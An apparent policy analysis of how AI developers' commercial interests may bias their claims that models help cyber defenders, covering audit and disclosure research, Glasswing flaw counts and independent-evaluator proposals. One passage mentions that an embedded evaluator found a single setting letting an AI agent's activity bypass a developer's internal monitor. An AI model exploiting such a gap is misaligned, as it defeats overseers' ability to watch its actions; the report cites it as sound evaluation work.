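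Drug companies design and pay for trials of their own drugs, but a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they may sell them. AI developers mostly make that decision themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Sponsorship is associated with favourable results even where a regulator decides, so there is little reason to expect less bias from a developer that decides for itself.

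In another respect, the comparison is too hard on AI developers. A patient who recovers might have recovered without the drug, so only a trial can show whether it works, whereas a maintainer can check a single flaw directly. Medicine's figures are a better guide to broad claims, such as a lasting advantage for defenders, than to a report of a flaw in a particular program. They also provide little evidence on whether sellers play down harm to others. Lundh and colleagues could combine results on harms from only four of the papers they gathered, and the combined result was too imprecise to support a conclusion either way.

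### Surveys of cybercrime losses

Security companies had problems with unreliable figures long before they sold AI. Estimates of the cost of cybercrime often come from asking a sample of people how much they lost and scaling the answers up to a whole country. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2016) explain why such estimates tend to be far too high even when nobody means to mislead. Both worked at Microsoft, which sells security products, so they were criticizing the kind of estimate that helps their employer's sales.

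Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 people in a country of 200 million adults. Each dollar of reported loss then adds $200,000 to the national estimate. Say 19 people report losing $500 each and one reports losing $50,000.

- The 19 ordinary losses come to $9,500, which scales up to $1.9 billion.
- The single loss of $50,000 scales up to $10 billion.
- The national estimate is $11.9 billion, and one person supplied 84% of it.

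If that person had really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the estimate should have been $2.9 billion. A mistake in the other direction could not lower the estimate by as much, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Errors therefore don't cancel out, and the estimate tends to be too high.

In a 2006 survey of nearly 5,000 people, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers about identity theft that it judged invalid. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it. Victims may also be more willing than others to answer a survey about crime. If they are five times as likely to respond, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is.

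Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any survey that doesn't publish its method, or that gives the average loss without the median, the middle value when the losses are ranked by size. In the example, the average loss is $2,975 and the median is $500. A gap that wide suggests that a few answers account for most of the total.

The lesson applies less to AI developers' counts of flaws than to claims about money or time saved, which are harder to check. For example, Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a $1.5 million fraud, which is an average of $30,000 for each of Project Glasswing's 50 or so partners. A careless marketer could multiply that average by 10,000 similar organisations and claim savings of $300 million from one incident. Counts of flaws have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a few flaws probably account for most of the danger.

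### Antivirus tests and who sets the rules

Buyers of antivirus software can't easily tell how well it works, so they rely on laboratories that run the products against samples of malicious software. Laboratories commonly charge vendors for tests or for the right to advertise the results, which gives a laboratory a reason to keep vendors happy. The industry set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008 to improve the tests. Its members include vendors and laboratories.

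AMTSO adopted its first testing standard in May 2018, according to MSSP Alert. TechTarget reported that a laboratory following the standard must notify AMTSO and publish a detailed plan before the test begins, so that vendors can point out problems. This helps because a badly designed test can make a good product look useless. It also gives vendors advance notice of the test, and Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* (2019) notes that vendors outnumber laboratories within AMTSO.

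In September 2018, the testing laboratory NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, a case covered in SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry*. NSS Labs alleged that the vendors were using AMTSO's nominally voluntary testing standard to boycott laboratories that didn't follow it. It also complained that CrowdStrike and others had licence terms forbidding customers to test the software without permission.

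NSS Labs was a weak advocate for independent testing, however. It had tested CrowdStrike's Falcon with a copy it got through a reseller. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* reported that NSS Labs retracted the results and apologised when it settled a separate dispute with CrowdStrike. In August 2019 a judge dismissed the antitrust claims, partly because NSS Labs hadn't shown how the alleged boycott damaged the market. TechTarget reported that the judge allowed NSS Labs to try again, but it dropped the case, still insisting that the vendors disliked tests that exposed weak products.

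The ruling didn't settle whether the standard made tests more accurate or just easier on vendors. The dispute suggests that a tester can be independent without being competent, and vice versa. Vendors should be able to correct factual errors before publication, but if they could block a test, they could suppress accurate results as well as inaccurate ones.

AI developers have more control over testing than antivirus vendors had. NSS Labs could buy Falcon from a reseller, but nobody could buy Mythos Preview that way in April. However, no tester in the antivirus dispute was comparable to the UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't depend on developers as customers.

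### Auditors, analysts and rating agencies

A company pays its own auditor to check whether its accounts are accurate. By 2000, many American accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, and often did both for the same clients. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts could lose the consulting contract as well as the audit. In 2001 the energy company Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose the overstatement.

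Regulators tried disclosure first. In 2000 they required companies to reveal what they paid their auditors and for which services. Congress went further in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. This structural remedy removes part of the conflict instead of disclosing it. Such remedies are less common than they might seem. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, whatever else it contains.

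It is hard to say how much the ban itself improved audits, because the same law created a public board to oversee auditors and added many other rules, and Arthur Andersen's collapse was frightening the whole profession at the same time. A fall in false accounts after 2002 could have come from any of these. The ban also left the basic conflict of interest in place, since companies still pay for their own audits.

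Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues want a similar ban for AI in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). An organisation that evaluates a developer's models could not sell advice or help with fixing problems to that developer. They argue from incentives, not from measured improvements in audits. Several of them work for organisations concerned with AI evaluation, a field that would grow if governments adopted their proposals.

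The auditing ban fits an outside evaluator better than it fits Anthropic or OpenAI. An accounting firm can give up consulting and remain an auditor. Because a developer has built the model it is assessing, it would have to let someone else judge the risk or stop selling security products, and either would be a much larger change than the one Congress required of accountants.

Investment banks had a similar conflict, because their analysts advised the public on the shares of companies whose business the banks wanted. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral thesis, cites research showing that analysts issued about six buy recommendations for every sell recommendation in the early 1990s, and 50 for every one by the end of the decade. Less than a month before Enron went bankrupt, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it a buy. Readers learn very little from a favourable rating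 when almost all ratings are favourable. Praise from the security companies that resell Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has the same weakness, even if it is sincere.

Credit ratings are closer to an AI developer hiring its own evaluator. A bank selling a bundle of loans to investors pays an agency to rate how likely the loans are to be repaid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Strict agencies therefore risked losing business. Many bundles of risky mortgages got top ratings, and their value collapsed along with house prices.

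The crisis showed that the ratings were badly wrong, but not how much of the error came from issuers paying for them. The agencies also misjudged how many mortgages could fail at once, and they might have made that mistake even if someone else had paid. Issuers still pay for most ratings, so the crisis didn't lead to a large trial of other payment arrangements.

AI developers already choose and pay many of their outside evaluators, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let some of them work inside the companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun. They propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose managers would choose the evaluator. Similarly, US drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the FDA's reviews, but they do not choose the reviewers.

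Credit ratings are easier to check than a developer's claim that its model gives defenders an advantage. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, so anyone can compare an agency's ratings with what happened. No single event will prove the developer's claim wrong, so an evaluator who was too generous about it might never be embarrassed as the rating agencies were.

### Experiments on disclosing a conflict

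Disclosure is easier than any of these reforms, and it seems fair, since a listener who knows about a conflict can allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students estimated the value of each jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent a suggested value to an estimator.

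In one experiment, advisers helped estimators judge how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. In one group, the advisers, like the estimators, earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two groups, the advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Estimators in only one of those two groups were told this, in large bold type under the advice.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
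|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators trusted the advice less, but the typical gap between the advice and the estimators' answers grew by only about $2.50, which didn't offset the extra exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to mark the advice down, or because they felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

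The experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice often pushed them towards the truth. Their average answer after disclosure was almost exactly right, and the errors were larger because individual answers varied so much. Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. The effect on advisers appeared again in a later replication of the house experiment, but the effect on listeners' estimates has been harder to reproduce.

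Disclosure works much better when advisers can refuse the conflict, because more of them then refuse it to avoid having anything to disclose. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help strangers guess how many dots in a large grid were filled in. When advisers could not refuse the conflict, they overstated the number by 29 dots on average if the conflict was hidden and by 92 if they had to disclose it. In a second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted payment, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. The average overstatement was then 8 dots with disclosure and 62 without.

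Anthropic and OpenAI can't avoid the conflict of interest that comes from having a model to release, so the first dots experiment is the closer match for that conflict. They could avoid some smaller conflicts, for instance by not letting sales staff influence what they publish about cybersecurity, or by giving up the right to approve an evaluator's report. If they were required to disclose such arrangements, they might drop a few.

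Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias directly, if listeners learn how good earlier advice was or can punish bad advisers. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure lowers bias where people think that clients should come first and raises it where they expect self-interest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that several of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A doctor who prescribes too much of a sponsor's drug usually believes in it, and nobody can prove that the doctor doesn't. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection is a good one.

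It also suggests where disclosure might help with AI. A developer that reports a patched flaw that never existed risks being caught, but one that predicts a lasting advantage for defenders can always say it was sincere. If Cain and Banker are right, disclosing the commercial interest will help least with such predictions, where it is most needed.

Laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public have had mixed results in practice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer drugs of several common types, including cheap generics, after the state adopted such a law. The federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies began paying more money to fewer doctors.

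Readers may not use a disclosure even when they have it. *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) describes a trial in which telling a journal's reviewers about authors' conflicts made no difference to how they rated the papers. In a survey by Barrios and colleagues, however, economists and members of the public said that a conflict would reduce their trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average. The amount of money mattered little. A consulting fee of $10,000 cut trust by 37%, and one of $1 million cut it by 44%.

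Control over the data mattered more. When a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper, trust fell by 52%, but when it gave up that right, trust rose by 12%. These figures measure what people believe about bias, not how biased the papers were. But if those beliefs are right, it matters more that Anthropic and OpenAI can decide which results outsiders see than that outsiders can't tell how much the companies earn from security.

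## What would have to be disclosed for the claims to be checked

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft hold most of the data that would show whether their models help defenders, and they decide how much of it to disclose. To check a claim that a model helps defenders, outsiders would need six kinds of information, each of which would make at least one distortion harder to hide.

| What the developer would publish | Distortion it would help expose |
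|---|---|
| Security revenue, prices and free credits, and who signed the cyber risk judgement | Overstating danger to sell protection, or understating it to release a model |
| The claim in a form that could turn out to be false | Overstating the benefit |
| Every reported flaw, with how many were false, confirmed and fixed, and how quickly | Overstating the benefit |
| Hours that maintainers and security staff spent, and the cost of computing | Leaving out burdens on others |
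| Measures of success chosen before the work began | Picking flattering figures afterwards, or moving a threshold |
| Known misuse of the same model over the same period | Understating danger, or leaving out risks to others |

### What each item would have to contain

Revenue and prices show how strong the commercial motive is. The name and job of whoever signed the risk judgement, and whether their bonus depends on security sales, show how close they were to the sales side. These disclosures are the weakest by themselves, because experiments have found that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest sometimes exaggerate more than those who don't.

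A promise of "a durable advantage" for defenders can't be proven wrong, because it has no date or measure. A testable claim specifies which defenders will benefit, compared with what, by what measure and over what period. For example, a developer could claim that over six months the security teams of 50 named companies will fix twice as many serious flaws per working hour with its model as they did with their previous tools. The developer should also disclose who grades the flaws, ideally someone who doesn't know which tool found them.

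A developer that counts its tool's reports has to include the false ones, since even a tool that catches 90% of flaws can produce mostly false reports. It also has to define "false", and should publish the false-positive rate both with and without ordinary bugs reported as vulnerabilities. By curl's verdicts, the rate for Anthropic's free scanner was 89% if such bugs count as false and 9% if they don't.

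Patching speed is also easy to misreport, because an average like Anthropic's two weeks may cover only the flaws that maintainers have already patched. The better figure is the share of flaws patched within a set time of being reported, out of all those reported at least that long ago.

The hours other people spend handling a developer's reports are the hardest item to collect. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches. It had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed serious flaws. If a developer published these hours per confirmed flaw, readers could see whether its reports were getting easier to handle as their number grew.

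Choosing measures in advance stops a company from running a programme, looking at ten statistics and announcing the best one. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly argue for numerical thresholds of danger, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. Magic, an AI company they list, has a threshold that a model reaches if it makes finding new zero-days at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. A developer could set a matching target for defenders, such as halving the cost of finding and fixing a serious flaw. Fixed numbers would also have shown whether Anthropic raised its threshold between January and September.

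Figures on misuse need to cover the same model and the same months as the figures on benefit. They would include accounts closed for hacking, known break-ins and cases of unauthorised access. A developer can count only the misuse it detects, so one that looks harder will report more. Each developer should therefore also publish how much of the model's use it monitors.

### The 10,000 flaws, item by item

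Anthropic's statement that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws is a good test of the list, because Anthropic has published a lot of related information.

| Item | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Token prices; credits of up to $100 million | Security revenue; what partners paid |
| Who signed the risk judgement | No name in the May announcement or the June update | Name, job and any link to sales |
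| Which defenders | About 50 organisations, some of them named | Findings for each partner, apart from a few examples |
| Compared with what | "Several" partners found bugs more than ten times faster | Which partners, which earlier tools, how many staff |
| Measure | Flaws of high or critical severity | Who graded them |
| Period | About one month | Exact dates for each partner |
| Reports made | None | Total before anyone checked them |
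| False reports | Cloudflare's opinion that its rate beat human testers' | A rate for any partner |
| Confirmed and fixed | Scattered examples | Totals |
| Speed of repair | No figure for partners' own code | Share fixed within 30, 60 and 90 days |
| Hours and computing cost | Token prices | Hours worked; tokens used |
| Measures fixed in advance | A promise to report within 90 days | Any target |
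| Misuse in the same months | Press reports of unauthorised access | Anthropic's own count |

The comparison with earlier tools is more useful than the 10,000 figure because it at least shows what changed. But it covers finding bugs, and the partners who reported a tenfold increase may have assigned more people to the search as well as using a better model. Mozilla's 271 repairs in Firefox would help fill the row on fixes if the 10,000 included those bugs, but it may not, because Anthropic lists Mozilla with its outside testers. In June Anthropic added that many partners were using the model to write patches, but it didn't say how many patches.

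As a rough estimate, each flaw would have cost $10,000 in computing if partners had used all $100 million in credits on this search. They probably used much less in the first month, though some may also have paid for extra use. Staff time would add to the cost.

The 90-day custom that Anthropic cited in May no longer explains the missing detail. For flaws found by 22 May, the 90 days ended by 20 August, and the 45 days or so that the custom allows after a patch would have extended the wait only to early October. The custom is also a poor fit for the partners' findings, because Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic itself discovers, and most of the 10,000 are presumably flaws that companies found in their own software.

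A better explanation is that the information belongs to the partners. A bank may not want anyone to know that it had 300 serious flaws, and Anthropic may lack permission to publish the figure or may not have it. That would justify leaving out the bank's name and individual count, but not a combined total for 50 organisations. Anthropic could have made contributing to that total a condition of the free credits.

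### Two public records that disagree

Anthropic publishes much more about open-source software. It keeps a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings, which VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, called "a meaningful first step" in June. The dashboard shows clear progress since Anthropic launched it:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
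| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those disclosed | 6% | 12% |

The largest number, 37,966 candidates, is the least informative. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone sorted them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. Anthropic attributes this to a shortage of people, and its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck.

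Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patched flaws, but the ledger marks only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's harsh review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), focused on the lower number and objected that the ledger had gained just 15 fixes since early September. But VulnCheck had noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches when the ledger showed 202. The dashboard count therefore rose by 208 over roughly the same period, or about 100 repairs a month, while the ledger figures suggest that repairs have nearly stopped.

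The higher figure, 629, is probably closer to the truth than the 217 vulnerabilities the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck says Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, and VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the 217 without mentioning the 629. Still, Anthropic publishes both numbers and could briefly explain why they differ.

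The share of reviewed findings that proved real is harder to explain. EconoTimes gives 4,576 valid findings out of 5,008 (91.4%) on 26 August and 6,009 out of 6,376 (94.2%) on 2 November. Between those dates, the number reviewed rose by 1,368, but the number valid rose by 1,433. This is possible only if reviewers reversed at least 65 earlier rejections or Anthropic removed some rejected findings from the count. Reversals would be corrections, but removing rejected findings would raise the success rate without any improvement in the model.

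VulnCheck also asked whether the rate accounts for the 1,654 findings marked as duplicates in the ledger and the 419 that Anthropic withdrew. A published definition of each column, with a note whenever an old entry changes category, would answer this.

Poireault writes that Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, up from 1,129 in May. It is unclear how many of these reports are counted among the 5,087 disclosed flaws.

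VulnCheck also supplies part of the misuse record. It traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have exploited. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that defenders patched the flaws in time, which was Glasswing's purpose, or that attackers preferred easier methods such as stolen passwords.

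### Who chooses the checker

Outsiders could find these problems only because Anthropic published enough numbers to compare. Checking the partners' flaws would require access to private records. Two papers from autumn 2026 describe different ways to arrange that access.

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a common fund. An independently governed administrator would run the fund and choose an evaluator for each job under published rules. The company being evaluated could object that the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but it couldn't pick a friendlier one. Evaluators would write a plan before testing and record any later changes. The administrator would pay them for finishing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

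*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the developer, with the same access to systems, documents and staff as employees who do similar work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried this at Anthropic in March. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents, and found that changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitor. Someone reading only Anthropic's published documents would probably not have found this flaw.

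| Question | Kalkar and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The fund's administrator | Developer and evaluator agree terms |
| Who pays? | Companies, through compulsory fees | No fixed scheme; payment must not depend on the result |
| What may the evaluator see? | Whatever the approved plan requires; an arbitrator settles disputes | What comparable employees see; the developer must give reasons for refusing more |
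| What may it publish? | A short public statement; the full report goes to the company and the oversight body | Detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions |

Kalkar and colleagues have the better answer on how evaluators should be chosen and paid. Charnock and colleagues have the better answer on publication, because a short statement of an evaluation's scope, result and limits would not let a reader recalculate a success rate. The two designs could be combined by having an administrator assign the evaluators who work inside the company. However, Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluators who work on a developer's premises will come to ask the developer's questions.

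Experience so far supports some of that worry. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they got six days on site and couldn't query the model involved. OpenAI also had the right to redact any private information beyond an agreed description of the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed narrower redaction rights, under which a company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. But he would allow companies to redact "commercially sensitive" material, which for a company selling a scanner would include its false-positive rate.

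Charnock and colleagues designed their scheme to examine how developers control their own AI agents, but the benefit to defenders mostly appears outside the developer. An evaluator at Anthropic's offices could count the reports the model produced, but would need the partners' records to learn which flaws were real and which the partners had fixed. The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues fits better because it would have evaluators examine organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. It would also let an evaluator conclude that there was not enough evidence, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records. On the public record, an evaluator should conclude that there is not enough evidence to say how many of the 10,000 flaws defenders have fixed.

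### What existing law requires

Developers already have legal duties to disclose information, but most of these duties relate to the dangers of a model. The table shows how far four sets of rules cover the six items.

| Item | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | US advertising rules | Prospectus liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue; who signed | Internal responsibilities only | Internal responsibilities only | No | Revenue, if large enough |
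| Testable claim | No | No | No | No |
| Reports, false reports and fixes | No | No | Evidence must exist but can stay private | Only if the filing relies on them |
| Hours and cost | No | No | No | No |
| Measures fixed in advance | Thresholds for danger | Thresholds for danger | No | No |
| Misuse | Gravest incidents, to the state | Serious incidents, to regulators | No | As a risk to the business |

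SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. It also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. For hacking, the law mainly concerns attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A false claim about help for defenders might break the law if OpenAI relied on that help as part of managing such a risk, but an ordinary claim that a scanner finds many flaws would not.

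The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is that a model could help with cyberattacks, and must bring in qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. They give their detailed reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where the risks make that necessary. The regulator may therefore learn much more than customers do, but about how models help attackers rather than defenders.

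American advertising law comes closest to covering claims of benefit to defenders. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand to see the evidence. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what experts in the field would expect and how much harm a false claim could do. In 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, for overstating what its scanners detected. If the FTC treated the May announcement as advertising, which is plausible since it also promotes Claude Security, Anthropic would need records to support the 10,000 figure. The claim of "a durable advantage" would be much harder to challenge because it is a prediction. A company can also keep its evidence private unless the FTC asks for it.

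Liability for a share prospectus is stricter but narrower. Investors who buy shares issued under a filing can sue the company if the filing misstated an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Opinions get more protection, though a company can be liable if it didn't believe the opinion or hid facts that undercut it. The rule covers only the filing and protects only investors, so it wouldn't apply to a number that appeared only in a blog post, and a hospital that bought a poor product couldn't recover anything under it.

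A prospectus also doesn't have to show security revenue separately. Under US accounting rules, a company generally reports a line of business separately only if its managers run it as a separate unit and it accounts for at least 10% of revenue, profit or assets. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so on the revenue test alone, it could earn more than $1.6 billion a quarter from security without having to report it separately.

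### What the new laws and bills would change

Newer laws deal with the choice of evaluator. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit by competent, financially independent outside auditors, who will check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and the law. A law California passed in September 2026 lets the state officially recognise evaluators, but it doesn't require any developer to use one.

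Under the version of the FRONTIER AI Act introduced in Congress in July, evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months. By December it was one of three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. This would provide the access that Charnock and colleagues want without letting the developer choose the evaluators.

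Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is weaker on this point. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence. Without licensing or assignment by someone else, a developer could go on hiring evaluators it likes, though requiring a licence could keep out capable small groups and wouldn't guarantee good work. Kalkar and colleagues add that the bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

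All these proposals are about whether a model is too dangerous, so an evaluator appointed under one of them would have a reason to examine the benefit to defenders only if the developer cited it to justify a release. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring a developer that cites the benefit to submit the evidence for it along with the evidence on risk. Schneier and Lie's proposal for compulsory publication of aggregate results would go further because it would apply whether or not the developer cited the benefit.

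### Would disclosure help attackers?

The most serious objection is that a list of unrepaired flaws would help criminals. None of the six items requires such a list. Most are totals, and Anthropic already publishes totals for open-source software without revealing how any unpatched flaw works. A total that is too detailed could still show attackers where to look, for example if a developer reported that one small program had three critical flaws awaiting repair. To avoid this, the developer could combine small groups or give a range such as "fewer than ten".

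Developers can publish the details after a delay, and that delay is shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because someone else is increasingly likely to find the same flaw with AI. If so, secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger's entries, which fits that explanation, but nearly all of them appeared after early September and may partly reflect a clean-up of old records.

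Cryptographic commitments can make delayed disclosure more trustworthy. AI News Verified, a small news site, describes Anthropic's ledger as a way to prove that findings existed without revealing them early. The hashes that Anthropic published in April did the same job, but a company could publish 1,000 hashes and later reveal only the 100 best findings. An evaluator could prevent that kind of selection in four steps:

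1. The developer or its partners write up every finding, add a long random number to each so that nobody can guess the text, and publish all the hashes.
2. The evaluator then picks a random sample from the published list.
3. The partners show the evaluator those findings in private, and the evaluator recalculates the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the text.
4. The evaluator publishes how many were real, serious and fixed, without describing any of them.

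The developer commits to the whole list before it knows which findings the evaluator will pick, so it can't tidy up only those findings. It could still leave bad reports off the list. To catch that, the evaluator would have to compare the list with the model's logs, which is a good reason to have someone inside the company.

### Trade secrets and cost

Companies are entitled to protect their methods, but few of the six items reveal any. A count of false reports may embarrass the seller, but a rival couldn't learn from it how to build a better scanner. Computing cost is more sensitive because it could reveal how efficiently a company runs its models, so an evaluator could see the exact figure and publish a range. Under SB 53's sensible rule for such disputes, a developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe what sort of information it removed and why, and keep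 the full version for five years.

Checking would cost less than the size of the claims suggests, because an evaluator doesn't have to examine all 10,000 flaws. With a random sample of n findings, of which a share p turns out to be real, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 90% of a sample of 400 findings were real, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or about 3 percentage points. If each finding took an expert four hours at $200 an hour, the check would cost $320,000, about 0.3% of the credits Anthropic offered to Glasswing's participants. The actual cost could easily be several times higher, because some flaws take days to reproduce and partners would have to supervise access to their code, but it would still be small compared with the programme.

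The expense would be harder for small developers to afford. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a disclosure rule could use the same threshold. Asking all open-source maintainers to log their hours would take up more of their time and add to the burden that the figures are supposed to measure, so a developer should pay a random sample of them to do it.
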